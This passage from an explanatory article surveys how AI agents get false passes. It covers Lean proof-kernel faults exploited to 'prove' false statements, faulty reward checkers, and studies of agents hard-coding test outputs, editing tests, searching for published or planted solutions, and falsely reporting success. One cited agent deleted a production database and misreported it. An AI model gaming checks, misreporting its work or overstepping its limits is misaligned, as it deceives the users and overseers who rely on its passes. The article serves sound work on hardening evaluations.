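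The two kernels had failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel didn't check one part of certain complicated data-type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version didn't verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof passed both kernels because the part that Lean's kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda fault, which was fixed a week before the Lean fault was reported. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both faults were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

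### More faults in the following weeks

The notes for Lean's release of 10 August 2026 list at least five faults that could let the kernel accept a false proof, including the two from July. Comparator was exposed to only two of the five, the Collatz fault and a new one. Also running nanoda guarded against both.

In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The notes for Lean's release of 14 September 2026 describe the causes:

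- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made some later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a logical statement, it assumed that it wasn't and skipped a check.
- A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow. The resulting corruption could mislead the kernel on a computer with enough memory.

Nanoda rejected the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the first fault but accepted the one that used the second. Unlike in the Collatz case, a single idea was enough to make both kernels accept a false proof.

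Proof assistants other than Lean have had kernel faults too. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven in Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, acknowledges that people have also found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

These discoveries give little reason to doubt mathematics that people have formalized in good faith. Selsam's three faults require deliberately constructed input that ordinary Lean code doesn't produce, and the Collatz proof had to bypass the part of Lean that normally checks definitions before the kernel sees them. Such faults matter much more when an agent keeps trying until a proof passes, because it may find an input that an honest author wouldn't write.

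### Do fast repairs and second checkers solve the problem?

Lean's developers repaired the Collatz fault within an hour of the report, but a quick repair depends on somebody reporting the fault. An agent that finds a fault while trying to pass a task may use it instead of reporting it.

Repairing a faulty kernel also does nothing about the proofs it has already accepted, so the user has to keep those proofs and check them again with the new version. This is usually practical because checking is fast. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, estimates that checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 minutes with Nanoda, and about one minute with the fastest checker.

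Running a second kernel makes a false pass harder to produce, since the agent needs a proof that both accept. But the two kernels' failure rates can't just be multiplied. If each kernel independently accepted one in a million random faulty proofs, both would accept only one in a trillion. Kumar's proof, however, targeted a weakness in each kernel, and one suitable expression was enough to combine the two weaknesses. The September fault broke the assumption of independence even without such a combination.

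Whether two checkers have related code doesn't reliably predict whether they share faults. The arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* says that this checker derives directly from the official kernel and isn't really independent. It had the Collatz fault too, but Lean's developers believe it did not have the September fault that nanoda shared with the official kernel. It is safer to use several kernels, including one with a substantially different design. One newer checker, lean-inductive-models, translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones, and it caught both false proofs based on the first September fault.

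In late November 2026, the arena was testing 36 kernels on 97 invalid proofs. The current versions of Lean's official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine of the 36 kernels accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. A kernel with a perfect score avoids the errors these proofs test for, but the faults of July and September were ones nobody had yet written a test for.

Even if a false proof passes every kernel, people may still notice the error. A security specialist and a Lean programmer have bet $256 on how long that could take. The security specialist wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The proof could exploit a bug or subtly misstate the theorem.

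The Lean programmer and the security specialist both expect AI models to find more faults in Lean. The programmer is betting that a proof that exploits one would look strange to anyone who examined it with Lean's own tools. For example, writing the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error. The security specialist expects models to get better at hiding such exploits, and both worry about a small one inside a proof of millions of lines. The Collatz proof wouldn't have settled the bet, because reviewers soon saw that it was cheating. The bet's deadline is in the second half of 2027.

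### The software underneath

A kernel also relies on other software. The counter that overflowed was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory for every Lean program, so kernels that don't use this runtime were unaffected. Lean's September release also stopped accepting old versions of a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases.

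*Fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures, can find faults in this surrounding software. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file restores the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory faults in the code covered by the proofs, but it found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean up to then, and another fault in lean-zip's unverified archive reader.

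### Fuzzing a reward checker before training

Most checkers used to train AI models are ordinary programs with no kernel. They look for an answer in a model's output, compare it with the expected one and award a score. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) proposes fuzzing them before training begins.

Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic questions, small programming exercises and *tool calls*, which are structured messages that tell another program what to do. A generator then produced wrong answers that such faults might let through. One arithmetic checker accepted any answer whose first number was correct, so if the right answer was 12, it would accept "I first got 12, but the final answer is 15".

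Ray then added stricter requirements one at a time and counted how many wrong answers still passed:

| Task | Requirement added | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | First number in the text is right | 100 of 120 |
| | Answer is marked as final | 28 |
| | Value matches closely | 0 |
| Tool calls | Required fields are present | 437 of 500 |
| | Tool is the right one | 374 |
| | Values are right | 187 |
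| | No extra fields | 124 |
| | No field appears twice | 62 |
| | Output contains nothing else | 0 |
| Code | Passes visible tests or prints the right text | 55 of 100 |
| | Returns the right value | 26 |
| | Passes hidden tests too | 0 |

The high rates at the start don't show how common such faults are in practice, because Ray added the faults. The size of each drop also depends on which wrong answers the generator produced and on the order of the requirements. The table is more useful as a list of mistakes to look for, most of which are easy to make. For example, if a tool call contains the same field twice, the program that reads it may silently keep only one value, so the checker never receives the other.

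A search doesn't need to know the checker's code to exploit such faults. When Ray drew answers from a fixed pool and used only the faulty checker's score as feedback, the search found a false pass within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four attempts in every trial. It never found one against the strict checkers. The pool contained many wrong answers made for this purpose, so a model in training could take longer.

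Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. Math-verify, which compares mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text, but the model hadn't marked it as its final answer. These are false passes only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it could produce more false fails on a wider range of formats.

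A third checker, jsonschema, also accepted no wrong answers, but it couldn't read any of the 80 tool calls in the test and so judged none of them. A fuzzing report should therefore count answers the checker couldn't read separately from those it read and rejected. It should also include correct answers, so that false fails show up.

Ray's method compares a checker with a stricter one and examines the answers on which they disagree. Each disagreement is either a false pass by the looser checker or a false fail by the stricter one, and somebody has to decide which. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both checkers make, or one that appears only on answers the generator never produces. The false Collatz proof got through because both kernels accepted it, so there was no disagreement to examine.

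## Finding how an agent can pass without doing the task

An agent rarely needs a fault in a proof kernel to get a false pass, because most criteria have much wider gaps. The exploits that researchers have observed differ in what goes wrong between the request and the pass:

| What the agent does | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special-cases a weak check | The criterion accepts work that doesn't meet the goal | A program stores the answers to the visible tests |
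| Changes the check | The checker stops enforcing the criterion | The agent edits a test |
| Finds the answer instead of deriving it | The criterion ignores where the answer came from | The agent copies a published solution |
| Reports success that didn't occur | The record doesn't match the world | The agent misreports what it did to a database |

Whether a copied answer is a false pass depends on the goal. Someone who wants a bug fixed may be happy with a fix the agent found online, but an evaluator who wants to know if the agent can fix such bugs won't accept it, because a copied fix doesn't show how the agent would do on a new problem.

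### Special-casing a weak check

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

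The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger on bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler for C. The agent submitted a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

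Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, although much of it is incomplete work. The distinction hardly matters to a user with a broken database, but it affects the remedy. When the researchers added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler task. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked feedback from the tests, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

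The main agents in the study used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now out of date.

### Changing the check and misreporting the result

An agent that can edit the tests, or the program that runs them, can pass without doing any of the work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley demonstrated this with an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. The remedy is to keep the official check where the agent can't change it and run it on the finished work, as Eureka and Comparator do for proofs.

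When an agent's own account is the evidence that it did the task, it can pass by giving a false report. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) mentions a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a change freeze and then misreported its actions. Asking the agent about its conduct isn't a dependable check either. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their attempts to cheat on its security tests, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have believed that the action was allowed, so an agent can give a misleading report without meaning to.

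### Looking up the answers to security puzzles

The security company Dreadnode studied how often agents look up an answer instead of working it out. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, in which an agent must exploit a weakness to recover hidden text. The agents could search the web, which has solutions to many such puzzles.

Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a standard instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately and not look for the answer, and a severe warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers left out 23 of the 1,518 runs because one model had ended most of those 23 almost immediately. A language model audited every transcript, a program searched for signs it had missed, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

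| | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs that passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs that passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

When the agents were given no instruction, they passed without cheating on 26.1% of runs, but an evaluator who counted only passes would have reported 41.5%. The lower figure still understates what the agents could do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without the instruction and cheated on 11 of them. With the standard instruction, it passed 20 and cheated on none. A pass that involved cheating is therefore poor evidence that the agent has the skill, and no evidence that it lacks it.

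The figures also depend on what the researchers counted. They treated any search for a puzzle's published solution as cheating, even if it found nothing useful. An earlier audit of Cybench, which used a narrower definition, found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. In the condition with no instruction, nobody had told the agents not to look up solutions, and 161 of the 167 runs with an attempt to cheat involved web searches. The 33.0% therefore measures how often agents used a route that the criterion left open. The condition with the severe warning is a better test of whether agents disobey.

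Even with that warning, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent looked for the answer in its own computing environment rose from 15 to 20. Because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, a change of up to four puzzles for a single model could be due to chance.

### Planting the answers

Judging transcripts is difficult, because an auditor has to decide what the agent was trying to do. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid this by planting something for the agent to find. They took 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and added a folder to each that contained the reference solution and the tests. Monitoring software recorded every time the agent opened these files. Five models tried all the tasks with five levels of warning, and the table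 gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the files:

| Model | No warning | "There may be a loophole" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
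| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning about a loophole is the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew exactly where the loophole was would normally remove it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not lower it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More specific prohibitions worked better, but they can also have gaps. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. It executed the reference solution and the tests, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

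These rates measure how often agents accessed the files, not how often they passed without doing the task. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A user who reads such a report can decide whether the pass counts, but the disclosure is lost if a program records only the score. The monitoring also misses every exploit that doesn't touch the planted files, so the true rate of reward hacking may be higher.

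### Searching when there is nothing to find

An agent might open a planted solution just because it comes across it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the answers and checked whether agents searched for them anyway. Nine models each tried 20 difficult tasks three times, all from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code.

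Nearly every model searched for the official fix on at least some tasks. Typically the agent began with an honest attempt, got stuck, and then looked for later versions in the project's history. If that failed, some agents searched deeper in the stored history or across the rest of the computer. On two of the 20 tasks, no model searched for the fix, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues also found more reward hacking on harder tasks, but in their study half of the first accesses to a planted folder came in the first quarter of a run, probably because the folder was easy to notice.

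None of these searches could succeed, so they produced no false passes, but they show that closing a gap doesn't stop an agent from looking for one. Gui argues that the models learned the habit during training in environments where the answers had leaked, though the study didn't examine how they were trained. Some of the recorded actions are ambiguous. Listing installed software can be part of a search for the answer, but it is ordinary work when the task is to repair a build. Gui accepts this for one task, the only one on which Claude Opus 4.8 had any recorded action.

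### Why cheating rates from different tests can't be compared

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes newer models, in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

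| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Claude models come from a news report in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

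All these models faced the same scenarios, so it is reasonable to compare them with one another. It would be a mistake to set GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% beside Claude Opus 5's 30.7% on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and conclude that one cheats almost forty times as often. The results for a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much depends on the test. Its rate on AISI's security tasks comes from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and the others come from Roth and colleagues:

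| Test | What counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Reward hacking on coding tasks | At most 2% |
| AISI's security tasks | Actions outside the task's scope or against its rules | 12.6% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening the planted files | 34.5% |
| The same, told not to open solutions or tests | Opening the planted files | 0% |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the request | 78–100% |

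A measured cheating rate depends on which shortcuts are available, how hard the task is to do honestly, what the agent has been told, and what the evaluator can detect. Some studies count every attempt to cheat and others count only successful ones, and the percentage may be a share of all runs or only of those that passed. The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three of their tests, GLM-5.2 cheated most on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least on ImpossibleBench.

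An average can also hide a serious problem. A model that cheated in every run of one Gray Swan scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4%, but someone whose task resembled that scenario would get a false pass every time.

### When every pass is a false pass

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes much of the doubt about what counts as cheating. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written request. For example, the request might be to sort a list in ascending order, while an altered test requires [3, 2, 1] for the input [3, 1, 2]. No program can satisfy both the request and the test, so the pass rate is the rate of false passes. The agent should report the contradiction.

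This assumes that the written request takes priority over the tests. A programmer given a vague request and a precise test might sensibly follow the test, so it helps to tell the agent which to follow. Kouremetis and colleagues report that, in the original study, stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

An agent can do damage by following a wrong test. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a task in which the user asked for a defence against a known attack on user sessions, but an altered test required behaviour that the defence prevented. The agent removed the defence and correctly reported that all the tests passed, but the software was now less secure than the user had requested.

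Their tool, SpecGuard, looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work. One AI agent reads the request and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two so that each test runs against the specification. In the sorting example, the specification returns [1, 2, 3] and the test requires [3, 2, 1]. Lean's kernel can confirm the mismatch by calculation, which proves that any program that agrees with the specification fails the test.

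Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software issues, after altering their tests. SpecGuard can answer "conflict", "no conflict" or "inconclusive". With Claude Fable 5 it detected the most conflicts, 72.8%. With GPT-5.6 Sol it detected fewer but had the highest share with a proof:

| Result with GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
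| Conflict detected | 57.0% | about 60% |
| Conflict proved | 51.1% | none |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | none |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge, which is the result the paper emphasizes, but this is because its checks were inconclusive on about a third of the tasks. The judge detected slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's main advantages are that it can return an inconclusive result and that anyone can recheck its proofs. A cautious user could hold back the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones, which would stop about 92% of the altered tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones.

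A proof that two formal statements conflict doesn't show that the task is broken unless both statements are faithful formalizations. The researchers inspected 60 of the proofs and judged the formalizations faithful in 52, weak in 2 and wrong in 6. They also tried the tool on 22 contradictions that had arisen naturally in recent GitHub projects. It detected 9 and proved 8 of those, was inconclusive on 12, and missed one.

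SpecGuard can't detect when a test suite is too weak. A suite that tests sorting on only a few lists doesn't contradict the request to sort, so SpecGuard would report no conflict, even though a lookup table could pass.

### Can better training solve the problem?

Differences between models suggest that much of this behaviour is a learned habit. On Gray Swan's scenarios, models with the same opportunities had rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%. AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, also concludes that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability". Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model could solve and how often it tried to cheat. If training can produce the habit, better training should be able to reduce it, and the newest models from OpenAI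 and Anthropic may be evidence that it has.

But a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. The best example is Claude Opus 4.8. In Gui's study it made no clear attempt to find the answers, but it tried to cheat on 65.2% of the Dreadnode puzzles when it had no instruction about cheating, and on none after the severe warning. It most likely regarded a web search as permitted until someone prohibited it, and training a model to obey rules doesn't help when nobody has stated the rule.

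Other agents can also influence whether a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. An agent could read that instruction as permission. But among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for teams.

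A low cheating rate makes a pass more trustworthy, but how much more depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent gets a false pass by cheating on 0.8% of its runs. If it also completes the task honestly on half of its runs, fewer than 2% of its passes are false. If the task is harder and it succeeds honestly on only 1% of runs, about 44% of its passes are false. The studies also suggest that agents cheat more on hard tasks.

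Both explanations seem right, but they concern different parts of the problem. Training changes how often an agent uses a gap, which is a good reason to choose one model over another, but it doesn't make an insufficient criterion sufficient. The agent's restraint can support a guarantee only if it holds in every situation the task could produce, and none of these tests shows that for any model. For now, it is safer to treat good behaviour as extra protection and still look for gaps in the criterion.

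### A procedure for testing a criterion

A few deliberately bad submissions will expose many gaps before an agent finds them. Whoever sets the criterion can try the following, in an isolated copy of the environment:

1. **Submit an empty solution.** This can be an empty file or the starting code, unchanged. If it passes, the criterion doesn't require any work. The check for ascending order fails this trial, because it accepts an empty list.
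2. **Submit a solution that is known to be wrong.** A good choice is a correct solution with one essential step removed, since it resembles the work of an agent that nearly finished.
3. **Submit a hard-coded solution.** It should return stored answers for every case the agent can see and something wrong for the rest. If it passes, the check needs new inputs that the agent can't predict.
4. **Remove access to the answers.** The agent shouldn't be able to reach the reference solution, the hidden tests, later versions of the project or published solutions. It also shouldn't be able to change the tests or the score.
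5. **Submit a correct solution that differs from the reference.** If it fails, the check is demanding something that the task doesn't require, which pushes an honest agent towards guessing what the tests want.

It also helps to ask a capable agent to pass the check by any means it can find. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) did this in more than 40,000 runs on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and confirmed that 331 of the tasks were exploitable. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), agents that couldn't see the checker's code found exploits for 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

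Fixing the first exploit is often not enough. On one task, agents found three independent ways to pass, each by faking a different thing that the check tested. Whoever maintains the check should repeat the whole procedure after every repair and whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission.

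## Judging a pass when there is no proof

Few people would write a formal specification for booking a flight, researching a market or updating a budget. People who accept this kind of work from an agent rely instead on evidence, such as the final state of the files and databases, a log of the agent's actions, or another model's judgment of both. These checks sometimes pass incorrect work, so it matters how often they do and how many attempts the agent gets.

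### Checking the final state

A reservation in the airline's database is the most direct evidence of a booking. A record that the agent made the right call to the booking system is weaker evidence because, as Zhu and Cai point out, a correct call doesn't show that anyone authorized the action or that it had the intended effect.

A final-state check should also cover what must stay the same. For a flight booking, it could require one new reservation with the right flight and passenger, one matching payment, and no other change to the database. If it only required the reservation, an agent could book the seat twice, or cancel someone else's booking to make room, and still pass. Comparing copies of the database from before and after the run would reveal either error.

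Other side effects don't show up in the database. For example, an agent could email a customer's address to a stranger without changing any booking. To catch this, the checker needs a log of the agent's actions. The surrounding software has to record that log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out.

The final-state checks in published benchmarks often have gaps. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. For 23 of these, the benchmark checks nothing else. The checks for another 33 tasks accepted at least one run with a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and caught only about half of such errors.

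A check can also summarize the final state too coarsely. In a data-processing task from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the evaluator compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so an agent that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

### When the agent declares that it has finished

An agent that works alone also has to recognize when the task is done. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested this with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent sees only the view from its own position and isn't told whether an action worked. It has to end each task with a report. VIGIL gives one score for reaching the required state and another for both reaching it and reporting it correctly.

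Two of the 20 models reached the required state almost equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL often kept moving around after completing the task, and in 66.1% of all tasks it ran out of steps without reporting anything.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite fault, making false reports in 69.9% of tasks, more than three for every correct one. Its two scores were only 4.1 points apart because it rarely reached the required state. A small difference between the scores therefore doesn't mean that an agent's reports are reliable. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress at all. The agent may have misjudged the situation or used the report to quit, and the experiment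 can't distinguish the two.

In a further test, the agents were told when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach, but not whether the task was done. With this feedback, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, completed and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's share rose by less than one point, although its false reports fell by 23 points.

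Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but the two scores are still worth separating because the failures need different remedies. Checking the final state exposes a false report, but catching an agent that never stops requires checking the state during the run.

### Generating a check for a new task

Most everyday tasks come without a check. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, which has a coding agent write one from the task description and the starting state, before any attempt and without a reference solution. Veritas gives the coding agent a description of the evidence the check will receive, general advice on writing checks, and, when the check can read messages from the agent attempting the task, a library of rules from fields such as banking.

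One of Veritas's rules is that the final state overrides the agent's account of what it did. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity and record this in the database. The researchers took a successful run and removed the step that recorded the verification. A check written without Veritas still accepted the run, because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation. Veritas's check looked for the database record and rejected the run.

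The rule library helps an agent check requirements that the task doesn't state. In an airline task, a customer with silver membership asked for the full free baggage allowance on a basic fare. One coding agent assumed the allowance was zero and wrote a check that rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With Veritas's additions, the same agent found a rule linking the allowance to membership, and its new check accepted the booking.

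Veritas's checks agreed with the official verdicts more closely than did checks from seven other coding tools using the same model. But on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of the attempts in which the agent did nothing and 89% of those with truncated or corrupted work. (These figures count a missing verdict as a mistake.) The researchers found that official checks, by contrast, tend to err by accepting wrong work.

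### Judging evidence against a rubric

Some requirements are hard to test with a program, such as that a report explains why spending rose. A *rubric* lists the requirements as separate criteria, and a model judges each one. A judge that reads only the agent's final message has to rely on the agent's own claims for most of them.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron that has to support each verdict with evidence. In one task, the user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent answered that the report was done. One of the 30 criteria was that the Amazon total in the report matched the account data. Sauron found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data that the agent had retrieved, so it marked the criterion as unmet. It works in three steps:

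1. An investigator searches the final state and the log, and makes specific claims, each with the place where the evidence is.
2. A separate verifier goes to that place and checks the claim. It compares exact values mechanically and uses a model for claims that need interpretation.
3. A finalizer accepts the investigator's verdict only if the verified claims support it.

If Sauron runs out of budget before it reaches a verdict, the criterion counts as unmet.

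People had labelled 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. Sauron, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 97% of the criteria they had marked as unmet, and they had marked 94% of the criteria it flagged as unmet. Its labels differed from theirs on 65 criteria. For 62 of these, the difference was in how the criterion was interpreted, not in the evidence, and Sauron's interpretation was most often the stricter one.

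Even a low error rate per criterion adds up over a long rubric. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so these figures imply that Sauron wrongly rejected roughly 2.6% of the criteria that were met. If such errors were independent, perfect work graded on 26 criteria, the average here, would have about an even chance of failing at least one. Anyone who requires every criterion to pass should therefore have a person review the rejections, or write the criteria so that strict and lenient readers would agree.

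In another test, the researchers inserted faults into 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The best rival judge, which had the full log, detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. Some of the faults were silent write failures, where an action that should change the state leaves it unchanged. Sauron found these by comparing the log with the final state. Two rival judges that had the full log flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones.

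### Running checks on the delivered work

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing what the agent delivered. One model works out the requirements from the task and a description of the starting files, without seeing the agent's work, so the agent's account can't narrow the requirements. Other models propose checks, run them on the delivered files and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict. It never gives a full pass if an essential check couldn't run or if the only evidence is the log.

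The researchers used Agent-as-a-Verifier to choose among five attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On the 36 tasks that had both right and wrong attempts, it ranked a right attempt highest 30 times, compared with 24 for a judge that scored the logs using the same model. These results are somewhat inflated because a tie for first place between a right and a wrong attempt counted as a success. They also measure only ranking, so they don't show how often the system would accept a wrong attempt if it were the only one.

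The six misses had three causes, each responsible for two:

- The system verified a wrong attempt by checking it against files that the agent itself had changed.
- It rejected the only right attempt because it read one phrase of the task too literally.
- It couldn't run the decisive checks, in one case because they needed an image model that wasn't available.

Agent-as-a-Verifier also rejected a program that the official tests had accepted. The program was supposed to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector quickly, but it failed on a matrix with entries as large as 10^23. The researchers call this reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary rounding bug, although the agent that wrote the program had run a test that showed a similar failure before submitting it. Whether the pass was false depends on whether the person who set the task cared about such extreme matrices.

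An agent that could use the verifier while working passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without it, but took about ten times as long.

### Retrying until something passes

All these checks accept some wrong work, so retrying has a cost besides time. Suppose each attempt is right and passes with probability *s*, and is wrong and passes with probability *f*. The agent tries again whenever an attempt doesn't pass, and submits the first one that does. The earlier failures don't affect which kind of pass comes first, so the submitted attempt is right with probability

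*s*/(*s* + *f*).

This equals the ceiling in Iyengar's formula, where *s* stood for all accepted attempts, right or wrong. For a checker with *f* = 0.02:

| | Easier task, *s* = 0.05 | Harder task, *s* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt gives a true pass | 5% | 0.1% |
| One attempt gives a false pass | 2% | 2% |
| First pass is true, with unlimited retries | 71% | 4.8% |
| First pass is false, with unlimited retries | 29% | 95.2% |
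| Average number of attempts | 14 | 48 |

Retrying therefore helps least on the hardest tasks. If the agent gets only one attempt at the harder task, it nearly always fails the check, so its user knows that the work isn't done. But the user nearly always receives a false pass if the agent can retry until it passes.

For 95% of passes to be right, *f* can be at most *s*/19, which is about 0.00005 on the harder task. By the 3/*n* bound for random tests, showing with 95% confidence that *f* is this low would take about 57,000 attempts with no false passes.

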